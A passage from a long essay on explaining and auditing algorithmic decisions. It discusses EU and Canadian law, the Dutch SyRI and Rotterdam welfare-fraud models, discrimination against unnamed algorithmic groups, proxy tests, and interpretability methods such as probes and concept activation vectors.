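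This right is wider than the GDPR's because it covers decisions that an official makes with a model's help, but it may require less detail about the model. The office could tell Rosa that a risk score led to the check and that an official then found undeclared savings. Those are arguably the main elements of the decision, even though she would learn nothing about the category.

It is also unclear when the right takes effect. In 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus amendments, which postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of the original proposal, describes a delay to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied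 since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so an authority could argue that the right covers no systems until those rules apply.

The text of Article 86 supports the literal reading, but a claimant who relied on it before December 2027 would probably face a dispute. Kennedys also mentions a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems used by public authorities, which an authority could use to argue for further delay. Neither date affects the GDPR's right to an explanation.

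Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The duty applies to services that store and publish material for their users, such as social networks and marketplaces, but exempts small companies. It probably does not cover a library catalogue that lists only the library's own stock, or the benefits office's model.

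Even if the duty did bind Tom's library, a general statement such as "we take account of when you borrow" might be enough, without any mention of Tuesday afternoons. He could not easily rely on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR either, since an unwanted picture book hardly affects him significantly, although he could still ask for a copy of his loan records. The strength of a public body's duty to explain depends on what it decides, so the library would have a stronger duty if it used a model to suspend someone's membership.

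The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets rules for Canada's federal departments. Before a decision, a department must tell people, prominently and in plain language, that it uses an automated system. Afterwards, it must give them a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made. Departments must also publish an assessment of the system's impact. These rules come from the text before its June 2025 amendments, which the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes as increasing transparency and strengthening testing and monitoring.

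The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* explains that the directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. This scope avoids most arguments about the word "solely". The phrase "how and why" is also useful because it covers two separate questions. The three conditions explain how the system selected Rosa. To explain why, a department would have to give some reason for treating those conditions as a sign of error, and it might struggle to do so if it knew only of the correlation.

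### SyRI: a model that the court could not inspect

The best-known European ruling on a government's risk model concerns SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch government used to detect benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Municipalities, the tax administration and other agencies could ask the responsible minister to link their data. The law allowed 17 broad categories of data, including work, housing, property, taxes and past penalties. If the model indicated an increased risk, the minister could send the agencies a risk report, which meant a person was worth investigating.

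On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Civil society groups and two individuals had brought the case. The court agreed with the government that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify some intrusion. But it found that SyRI was not transparent, that nobody outside the government could verify how it worked, and that the legislation did too little to limit how much data was used and for what purposes.

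The government gave the court only an outline of the model. A person scored points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer indicators, and the system ignored anyone whose total was below a cut-off. The government did not disclose the indicators, because people who knew them might adjust their behaviour.

Parliament's papers gave a few examples of possible indicators, including a person renting several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time, and a bank balance growing exponentially in a year. People can easily state these patterns and guess what an investigator might suspect. SyRI was therefore opaque because of secrecy and not, as far as anyone could tell, because its categories were foreign to people.

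The secrecy alone defeated several purposes of giving reasons. The claimants alleged that SyRI used deep learning, and the government said it was a simple decision tree. The court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but it could not check the government's description. The court also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. The legislation did not require anyone to tell them that a report existed, although the report could stay in a register for two years and the police could obtain it on request.

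The court was also concerned about equal treatment. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. With so much data, the model might make links based on poverty or an immigration background, and the court could not assess whether the safeguards prevented this. Officials checked the results for false positives, but the court considered this insufficient because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

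The government argued that a risk report was not a decision, since an agency still had to investigate before imposing anything. The court left open whether SyRI fell under Article 22 of the GDPR, but held that a report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed. An authority that uses a model only to select people for checks therefore still has some duty of transparency.

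The court did not decide whether an authority may use a category that it has disclosed but cannot make sense of. It came closest when it quoted the Council of State's Advisory Division, which advises the Dutch government on legislation. The division wrote that users of a self-learning system do not understand why it finds a link, and that an authority relying even partly on such a system cannot properly justify its decisions. The court did not need to adopt this view, because it assumed that SyRI was not self-learning at the time. It also left room for further legal safeguards to compensate for a lack of insight into the model.

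### Rotterdam: a model that investigators could inspect

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model shows what remains hard to explain once a model is no longer secret. After long negotiations, the city gave the model and its source code to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. It also accidentally disclosed much of the training data in a file of charts. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they then examined the model in detail.

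About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to give each of them a score between 0 and 1, and those in the top 10% were at risk of investigation. The city selected an average of about 1,000 people a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others had home visits, in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

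The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, financial problems and about 20 measures related to language. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), they also included the length of a person's last romantic relationship, whether they played sports and how often they had emailed the city. Fifty-four of the inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments of traits such as a person's ability to convince others.

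Rotterdam's model was a *gradient boosting machine*, a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It had 500 trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions. A tree with nine questions has ten end points, each with a number. To score a person, the model uses their answers to reach one end point in every tree, combines the 500 numbers and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

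Anyone with the file can do this calculation, and a list of the 500 end points would faithfully explain a person's score. But the Court of Justice later rejected this sort of step-by-step description as insufficient. The learned category is also hard to convey. There are up to 5,000 end points to combine, so two people the city calls "high risk" may have the same score for entirely different reasons.

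#### What the investigators could explain

Braun and colleagues measured how much gender mattered by changing it. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the unaltered data but almost 0.02 higher when only gender differed, so other characteristics of the women in the data must have partly offset the effect of gender.

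For parents, the difference was in the opposite direction. In the unaltered data, their share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the whole. When the researchers gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the group exceeded its expected share by only 9%. Much of the excess therefore came from facts that often go with having children, such as a past relationship. Saying that the model selects parents would describe the results fairly but explain poorly how the model produced them.

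Investigators could also trace an individual case. The Pulitzer Center article starts with a typical 30-year-old man at position 16,815 on the city's list, where everyone above 27,000 is at risk of investigation. It then changes his details one at a time:

| Change | Places gained | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
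| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The last change, trouble paying bills, takes her over the threshold for investigation, but it is not the only reason, because she would probably also have stayed below the threshold without the change of gender. How much each change moves the score may also depend on the order of the changes, because a decision tree can apply different tests to men and women. Being male can raise one person's score and lower another's, so no single statement about the effect of gender is true of everyone.

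#### What nobody could explain

Some difficulties came from the input data rather than the 500 trees. One input was a code for a person's language. About half the people in the data had the code 0, and they were over-represented in the high-risk group. When the journalists asked what the 0 meant, the city's director of income answered that the city did not know. An official could have told someone exactly how the 0 affected their score without knowing what it recorded.

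Other inputs lost their meaning when they were converted to numbers. The software recorded any general comment by a caseworker as 1 and an empty field as 0, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a note that they did. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their comments, so caseworkers could not have warned anyone.

The label "fraud" was misleading too. The training data covered 12,707 people the city had investigated, and about half of them had broken some rule. The records did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes on a form. According to the city, many people did not understand that they had to report small changes in their circumstances. A high score could thus mean that someone resembled people who had misunderstood the rules, but an official reading "risk of fraud" would probably assume deliberate fraud.

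The model's most important input was age, and younger people received higher scores. But Braun and colleagues found only 52 people under 27 in the training data, where a representative sample would have had about 880. The apparent link between youth and fraud may have resulted from how the city chose whom to investigate. It had used random checks, anonymous tips and campaigns that targeted particular groups, and it trained the model on the results of all three.

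The journalists could not test whether the high-scoring groups broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the outcomes of its investigations. According to the city's internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had some irregularity. If the 50% refers to the share of selected people with an irregularity, the model would have raised that share to about 32%, and roughly two in three investigations would have found nothing.

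The city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* that people invited to a re-examination could not clearly see what role the model had played in the invitation. It also found that the city had kept no traceable record of how it had settled ethical questions about the model. The city accepted all six recommendations and suspended the model that year. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* reports that a follow-up audit was considerably milder.

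An authority can avoid some of these problems by choosing a simpler model. Lighthouse Reports describes a later welfare model in Amsterdam that had only 15 inputs. It was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model designed to show how much each input adds to a score. An official could have told an applicant which inputs counted most, but would still have needed to justify using them.

### Do we ask more of models than of officials?

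Zerilli and co-authors argue that critics of opaque models apply a double standard. Human officials also act on patterns they cannot state. An experienced inspector may pick out a claim because something about it seems wrong, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be why she chose it. If we still accept her brief account, it seems unfair to demand a complete account of a model's inner workings.

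Rotterdam provides some support for this. Before and alongside the model, the city chose people to investigate from anonymous tips and by checking groups such as all the men in one postcode area. "Men in this postcode area" is a human concept that anyone can understand, but it is no better a reason to investigate one of those men than Rosa's late filing is to investigate her. The model's 54 inputs from caseworkers also contained human judgements that may have been just as hard to explain.

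The objection is weaker against current law, because the Court of Justice asked for a concise explanation and expressly did not require the full algorithm. Zerilli recommends something similar, but he would accept an explanation that merely predicts the output, while the Court requires one that describes the principles actually applied.

Testing a model can show more reliably than questioning an official whether a different fact would have changed a decision. Braun and colleagues could change one fact about thousands of people and see exactly what happened to their scores. A common reply is that people can question an official, and a court can ask the inspector whether she would have checked Rosa's claim if Rosa had been ten years older. But the inspector may sincerely give the wrong answer, and nobody can run the same experiment on her.

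When Rosa asks why her filing time should matter, the inspector can defend its relevance, or concede that it has none and drop the check. The model can't do either, so someone at the office has to answer for it. If that person knows only that the category predicted errors in the past, they can't give her any further reason.

Officials must also apply the reasons they give consistently. If the inspector says she checked Rosa's claim because Rosa had not declared her savings, she must treat the next claimant with undeclared savings the same way or point to a relevant difference. Labelling a learned category does not constrain the model in this way. If the office tells Rosa that it checks people whose "circumstances are changing", the model will still select people by amendments, filing times and house moves, and it may pass over a man who has just lost his job and separated from his wife.

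Retraining can also change which reasons are accurate. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the inputs were the same in the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions. A reason that was accurate for one claimant might have been inaccurate for another a year later, even if no official had decided to change the policy.

An authority could make the commitment that a model cannot by publishing the rule it claims to follow, keeping every version of the model, and testing each new version against the rule before using it. If the model selected someone the rule did not cover, the authority would cancel the check. This would be feasible for Rosa's three conditions. For Rotterdam's 500 trees, the authority would first have to find a rule that was short enough to publish and still matched what the model did.

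The double-standard objection is therefore persuasive against a demand for complete transparency, which no official could meet either, but it is much weaker against a demand for reasons that the authority will also apply in the next case. Stricter rules for a model are also somewhat justified when it ranks all 30,000 welfare recipients in a city, because a mistaken pattern would affect far more people than one inspector's habits would.

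What an authority or a library has to provide beyond a description of the learned category depends on who is asking:

| Who asks | What they need | Is a description of the category enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A library reader such as Tom | Why a book appeared and how to change the suggestions | Usually, if it is faithful and short |
| A claimant who disputes the facts | Which data counted, and what difference other values would have made | Yes, if she can understand it |
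| A claimant who disputes the ground | Why the category should count against her | No, she also needs a legal ground and evidence that the pattern is relevant |
| A caseworker | Signs that the output may be wrong in this case | Only partly, because the caseworker must also know when the pattern fails |
| A court | Proof of what produced the decision, and a lawful justification for it | No, it needs access to the model, the records and the tests |
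| An auditor | How the authority built the model, how often it errs and whom it affects | No, the auditor needs data on the whole population |

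## Unequal treatment of groups that have no name

If Rosa suspected the benefits office of checking migrants more often than others, she would know how to complain, because courts and officials recognise migrants as a group. It would be harder to complain on behalf of everyone who files late at night after moving house and repeatedly amending the form. These people have no name for themselves and probably don't know of one another. They form an *algorithmic group*, a set of people whom a model treats alike but society does not recognise as a group.

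Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, uses the term more broadly. Her examples include dog owners, sad teenagers, video gamers, single parents and poor people. Companies have used these categories for purposes such as advertising and pricing. People recognise some of these groups, but discrimination law generally does not protect them.

She also mentions employers who favoured job applicants using the Chrome browser, and lenders who judged borrowers by how fast they scrolled through a website. Both examples go back to 2013 press articles, so they are weak evidence of what companies do today. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) cites a Dutch consumer organisation's 2017 report that insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A.

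### Unprotected groups and incomprehensible groups

People can understand a group such as dog owners even though the law does not protect it. If lenders charged dog owners more, the owners could find one another and object. Wachter calls other groups "incomprehensible". Some are defined by inputs that mean nothing to people, such as single pixels or mouse movements. Others have familiar inputs but unfamiliar boundaries, as when an algorithm clusters people by how often they use certain words in their posts.

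Browser users are hard to place in this scheme. Anyone can understand a rule that favours Chrome, but few people would see why an applicant's browser should matter to an employer. Selbst and Barocas would call the rule nonintuitive rather than inscrutable, whereas Wachter's "incomprehensible" seems to cover both. The difference matters because an applicant who learns of the rule can switch browsers, but she can't be told how to leave a group that nobody can describe.

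### Why discrimination law does not reach these groups

EU law prohibits discrimination on listed grounds, such as sex, ethnicity, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse on one of these grounds. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. For example, the Court of Justice found indirect discrimination in a Spanish case about the pensions of part-time workers, more than 80% of whom were women.

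A claimant in an algorithmic group therefore has to link the group to a listed ground or persuade the court to recognise a new one, which Wachter shows the Court has been reluctant to do. It refused to treat obesity or chronic sickness as grounds of their own. In *Parris*, a man's partner could receive a survivor's pension only if the two had entered a civil partnership before the man turned 60, but the law did not allow them to until after that. The Court held that age and sexual orientation could not combine into a new ground if neither was enough alone. Algorithmic groups may combine dozens of facts, so this ruling is discouraging for their members.

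Claimants also have to know which group they were in. A rejected applicant rarely learns that her browser counted against her. According to *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025), indirect discrimination by algorithms can stay hidden and be difficult for a consumer to prove. Even if she finds out, she may struggle to show who was treated better, since the groups can change from one week to the next. A group may also be so mixed that no protected group within it is clearly worse off.

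Rosa is in a somewhat stronger position than a job applicant. Many scholars think a private employer may choose staff by zodiac sign or purple shoelaces, but a public authority has a duty not to act arbitrarily. The European Convention on Human Rights also has an open list of grounds, ending with "other status". Wachter cautions that, even so, a new ground has to be comparable to the existing ones.

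### Three routes to protection

Wachter considers three ways to bring algorithmic groups under discrimination law. One is to argue that they resemble groups the law already protects. Scholars usually justify protecting a group on the grounds that its members share a trait that they cannot change, or should not have to, and that is irrelevant to the decision. They also consider whether the group has a history of oppression and matters in social life. Dog owners, for example, chose to have dogs, and people who scroll slowly have no history of oppression. Irrelevance doesn't help much either, because a model can find a correlation that makes almost any trait look relevant.

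According to Wachter, the main theories of what makes discrimination wrong all assume that the person who discriminates treats others as inferior. But a lender who rejects applicants who scroll slowly probably has no opinion of them and just expects them not to repay.

The last route appeals to the purpose of discrimination law. Many scholars say the law should close gaps between groups, but that requires comparing a group with one that does better, and algorithmic groups may have no stable group to compare them with.

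Wachter concludes that none of these routes works as it stands. However, she finds that the theories about the law's purpose share the idea that people should have access to goods such as education, work and housing, and be able to plan their lives. Being placed in an algorithmic group can prevent this as effectively as prejudice can.

Legislators can also protect groups that courts will not. Wachter mentions the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which prohibits employers and health insurers from discriminating based on people's genes. People with a genetic predisposition to a disease were not a traditionally stigmatised group, and many of them don't know they belong to it.

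### Artificial immutability

Under discrimination law, decisions based on *immutable* characteristics, such as ethnicity, are suspect because people cannot change those characteristics. Wachter argues that membership of an algorithmic group is immutable in practice, because the way the model works gives people no control over it, even though their biology does not fix it. She calls this *artificial immutability* and identifies five sources. The examples below are hers, except for SyRI.

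| Source | Example | Can it affect a group with a familiar name? |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity: people cannot find out which group they are in or what defines it | The Dutch government kept SyRI's risk indicators secret | Yes |
| Vagueness: people learn too little to act on | A bank says that Facebook friends count, but not which friends or how much | Yes |
| Instability: the criteria keep changing | An applicant's browser counts against her today, and her shopping habits tomorrow | Yes |
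| Involuntariness and invisibility: the system records things that people cannot control or do not notice | Job-interview software tracks eye movements | Yes |
| Lack of a social concept: people have no idea or word for the group | A model groups people by signals from a motion sensor | No |

Only the last source depends on the category having no human concept. For example, a bank could keep a rule about single parents secret, describe it vaguely or change it every month. But opacity and vagueness are harder to fix when there is no concept, because even a bank that wanted to be open could not describe the group clearly.

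Wachter does not think that transparency alone is enough. An applicant who learns that software tracks her eyes still cannot control how they move.

A person's control over a criterion is not enough to justify using it either. Rosa can choose when she files, but the hour is still a poor reason for checking her claim. Wachter covers this with a separate requirement that decision criteria be stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and "empirically coherent", meaning they have a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision. The theory of immutability therefore explains only part of what is wrong with Rosa's selection.

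### If every classifier makes groups

One objection to extending discrimination law to these groups is that any classifier used on people groups them. A library's model might group everyone who borrows on Tuesday afternoons, and a doctor's model groups patients by their symptoms. If the law prohibited unequal treatment of every such group, nobody could use a model to make predictions about people.

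In the interview *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022), Wachter agrees that banning all grouping would be "mad". She would instead require a decision-maker to justify using a group if its members cannot control their membership and the decision could harm their life chances, such as in education, hiring, health care or criminal justice. The benefits office would therefore have to justify its checks, but the library would not have to justify Tom's picture books. A decision-maker can sometimes justify using even a trait that people cannot change, such as the eyesight of someone who wants to be a pilot.

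Wachter connects this to a "right to reasonable inferences" that she has proposed elsewhere. Before using a model, the decision-maker would have to show that:

- the data are an acceptable basis for drawing conclusions about people
- the conclusions are relevant to the decision and acceptable for that purpose
- the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. An office using an inscrutable category might show that it was reliable by testing it on new claims, but could hardly show that it was relevant if nobody knew what it was. In practice, the right might therefore rule out inscrutable categories for important decisions. That would be a real restriction on prediction, though much narrower than the one in the objection.

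It is harder to say whether algorithmic groups suffer enough to need protection as groups. Wachter concedes that membership may be brief and the harm small, such as a slightly higher price. She also cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that isolated arbitrary decisions are not a moral concern in themselves, but that arbitrariness at scale needs justification because it can systematically exclude people. On this view, one employer's preference for applicants who use Chrome matters little. But if most employers bought the same software, the same applicants could be rejected by all of them, and it might make more sense to protect those applicants as individuals than to define a new group.

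### Testing an unnamed category for a proxy effect

Some algorithmic groups overlap so much with a protected group that existing law may already cover them. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a group of people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987. This group has no name, but if 90% of its members have dark skin, a company that rejects them is in effect rejecting people by skin colour. Disadvantaging a protected group through a pattern that correlates with membership is called *proxy discrimination*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that deleting ethnicity or gender from the inputs does not prevent it, because a combination of other data, such as a person's browsing history, can reveal the same information.

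An auditor can test for a proxy effect without knowing what a category means. She needs a list of the people in it, their protected characteristics and the outcomes for everyone. Suppose the benefits office replaces its decision tree with a neural network, which forms a category that nobody can describe. The office checks every claim in the category and a random 10% of all other claims. In these invented figures, migrants make 2,000 of the 10,000 claims:

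| | Migrants | Other claimants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims in the category | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Share of claims in the category | 15% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Claims checked | 470 | 980 | 1,450 |
| Share of claims checked | 23.5% | 12.25% | 14.5% |

Migrants make 20% of all claims but 60% of the claims in the category. The office checks them almost twice as often as other claimants, a difference of 11.25 percentage points. The category accounts for the whole gap, because the expected difference would be zero if the office dropped the category and checked a random 10% of all claims.

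The office might reply that the category helps it find errors. Suppose that 30% of the claims in the category contain an error, compared with 10% of claims checked at random. The auditor should then calculate the error rate for each group separately. If the checks found errors in 60 of the 300 claims by migrants (20%) and 90 of the 200 by other people (45%), the category is a much weaker sign of error for migrants, and the office would find it harder to justify using it on them.

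#### How strong a link is too strong?

The auditor also has to decide when a category counts as a proxy. Correlation is a poor test because it averages over everyone. In the example, the correlation between being a migrant and being in the category is only about 0.23, because most migrants are outside it. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) therefore looks for the values of an input where members of a protected group are most concentrated. We can apply the same idea to a learned category by treating membership in the category as an input.

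A fixed limit, such as 95% of members, would be unfair to small groups, because they would have to be far more over-represented to reach it. Sharma instead fixes the strength of the evidence, measured by the *Bayes factor* B. This is the share of the protected group that falls in the category divided by the share of everyone else that does. Here B = 15% / 2.5% = 6. If π is the protected group's share of the population, its share of the category reaches the limit at

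T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 6, the limit is 60% for a group that makes up 20% of claimants, but about 16% for one that makes up 3%. Sharma lets the organisation choose B, so it could pick a lenient value. He works for the lender Upstart, and his tests used artificial and public data.

In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) writes that US law has no clear test for proxies either. He proposes comparing the available decision tools and choosing the one with the weakest total proxy power. Under his proposal, the benefits office might have to show that no other method of selecting claims, such as its old decision tree, was less closely linked to migration.

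Small categories can look like proxies by chance, just as some of the library's short loan windows looked meaningful. In a category of five claims, the migrants' share would reach 60% or more by chance about 6% of the time.

#### The Dutch student grants

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues applied a similar test to a real system in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a risk score to help choose which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the grant for living away from home. The score came from hand-written rules about the student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

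The researchers first grouped 214,599 students from 2014 without any data on their origins. Their algorithm repeatedly split the students into clusters so as to separate those whom the score treated differently. They formed the clusters from 80% of the data and used the other 20% to check that the differences were not due to chance. Only afterwards did they compare the clusters with figures on migration from the national statistics office:

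| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Students in the third cluster were more often in vocational education and tended to live closer to their parents. No everyday word covers this group, but students from migrant families were overrepresented in it. The researchers already knew from an earlier audit that the score disadvantaged these students, so the study shows that the method can recover a known problem but is weaker evidence that it would discover an unknown one.

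### What the test misses without protected data

Public authorities often don't have the data the test requires. The GDPR restricts collecting data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act allows an exception when such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is still uncertain how the two laws interact.

Statistics about groups can partly replace data about individuals. DUO's three characteristics had only 160 possible combinations, so the statistics office could report how many students with each combination had a migration background, without identifying anyone. This would not work for a model with as many inputs as Rotterdam's, because almost every person would have a unique combination.

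Lenders often estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses instead. According to Sharma, even well-calibrated estimates pull a category's figures towards the population average and hide some proxies. If the estimates moved the 60% in the example halfway to the average of 20%, migrants would appear to make up 40% of the category, and the Bayes factor would fall from 6 to about 2.7. Sharma suggests lowering the limit to compensate, but to do this the auditor has to know how inaccurate the estimates are.

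An auditor who has no information about a protected characteristic cannot detect a proxy for it. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a formal version of this, in which no input qualifies as a proxy if the background knowledge includes nothing about the protected characteristic. The auditor could still find that the office checks one cluster far more often than the others, but could not tell whether its members were mostly migrants, disabled people or neither.

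The test finds only links to the characteristics that the auditor looks for, so even complete data would not settle whether a category is fair. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that EU discrimination law does not cover a person's financial status and barely addresses wrong predictions. A lender that rejects applicants who scroll slowly could pass the test for every protected group and still refuse loans to thousands of people who would have repaid them.

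## Techniques that start from human concepts

The auditor in the benefits office could measure whom the neural network's category affected, but couldn't tell what the network was responding to. One way to find out is to start with a list of human concepts. A researcher can look for each concept inside the trained model, or the office can replace the model with one that must base its decisions on those concepts.

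### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a human concept from a model's internal numbers. Suppose a librarian wants to know whether the embeddings of a model trained only on library loans distinguish crime novels from other books. She uses the catalogue to label 400 titles as crime or not crime, trains a linear classifier on the embeddings of 300, and tests it on the other 100. If the probe does much better than chance, the embeddings contain information about the genre.

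The arbitrary axes of matrix factorisation don't matter for a probe, because it identifies a direction and can be retrained to find that direction after any rotation.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether probes could recover 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, from a network that identified 200 bird species in photographs. The probes were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for a network trained to predict the same attributes. The probes also scored lower on F1, which gives no credit for correctly reporting that an attribute is absent (0.77 against 0.92).

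A poor result like this could mean that the network identifies birds without the attribute, or that it represents the attribute in a way that a linear classifier can't detect. A good result doesn't show that the attribute affects the output, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. The benefits network's internal numbers might reveal whether a claimant owns a car even if owning one made no difference to the score. Koh and colleagues add that it is unclear how to alter the internal numbers so that only one concept changes, which makes it hard to test whether the concept affects the output.

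### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended probes so that they also measure influence. Their method finds a *concept activation vector*, a direction in the model's internal space fitted to examples of a chosen concept:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs.
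2. Run both sets through the network and record the outputs of the units in one layer, known as activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the side with the concept.

The *sensitivity* of the output to the concept C for an input x is then

S = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the list of activations, h is the score that the rest of the network computes from them, and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each activation.

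In an invented example, a benefits office uses a network with a layer of two units, a₁ and a₂, and wants to know whether irregular work raises the score for "check further". Officials pick out claims from people with irregular work, and a linear classifier separates these from random claims along the line 4a₁ + 3a₂ = 10. The direction perpendicular to this line is (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, √(16 + 9) = 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.8, 0.6).

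Suppose the rest of the network computes h = 3a₁ − a₁² + a₂ and selects any claim with a score above zero. The gradient is (3 − 2a₁, 1). Rosa's claim has the activations (1, 2), which give a gradient of (1, 1) and a sensitivity of 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.4. As a check, moving her activations 0.1 along v raises her score from 4 to about 4.13, close to the expected 0.14. Here are the results for her claim and three others that the network selected:

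| Claim | Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Claim B | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| Claim C | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| Claim D | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.6 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the share is 0.75. Kim and colleagues call this share the TCAV score, where TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors". The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so claim D counts as much as claim C, although D's sensitivity is a fifth as large. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that irregular work accounts for 75% of the decision.

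Any set of examples, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with different random counterexamples, and reject a concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

The method showed that, in two well-known image networks, stripes raised the score for "zebra" and red raised the score for "fire engine". It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although nobody had trained the networks on gender.

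Kim and colleagues checked TCAV scores against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions naming the class. Each network's captions had a different error rate. Testing the networks without captions showed how much each had relied on the pictures, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed that result. The researchers also showed 50 people *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. From the maps, people correctly judged whether a network relied more on the picture or the caption only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

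A medical test on a network that graded a diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 produced a finding a developer could act on. A type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade had a fairly high score for grade 1, which is consistent with the network often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised on the study said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less importance at grade 1.

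How accurately a vector's name describes it depends on the examples used to build it. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits in the CEO photographs. If most of the officials' examples of irregular work came from one district, their vector might likewise partly represent that district.

### Soft attributes in film recommendation

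Readers often want a book that is "funny" or "not too violent", but no catalogue has a definitive list of such books, and readers may disagree about which ones qualify. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) looked for these *soft attributes* in a film recommender. They trained it only on ratings, from a dataset of 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 people, and then fitted concept activation vectors to tags that people had added to the films. They used 164 common tags, because more than 28,000 of the 30,745 tags were on fewer than ten films each.

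The simplest method pooled everyone's tags and trained a classifier to predict whether a tag applied to a film. It was right 72.7% of the time. A second method compared only films tagged by the same person, since two people may agree on which film is more violent but not on how violent a film must be to deserve the tag. It ordered 80.3% of pairs correctly, which is a somewhat different measure from the classifier's accuracy. Results varied by tag, from 90.5% for "sci-fi" to 77.5% for "funny".

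Göpfert and colleagues expected to find vectors only for attributes that matter to people's preferences. To test this, they added an artificial tag for whether the release year was odd or even, which presumably has nothing to do with taste. Methods that fitted a single vector scored between 50.5% and 53.3%, barely above chance.

But the pooled method did no better on "comedy" (52.1%) than on the odd-year tag (51.9%). The other single-vector methods reached about 61% or 62%. People surely choose films partly because they are comedies, so failing to find a concept is weak evidence that it doesn't matter to the model.

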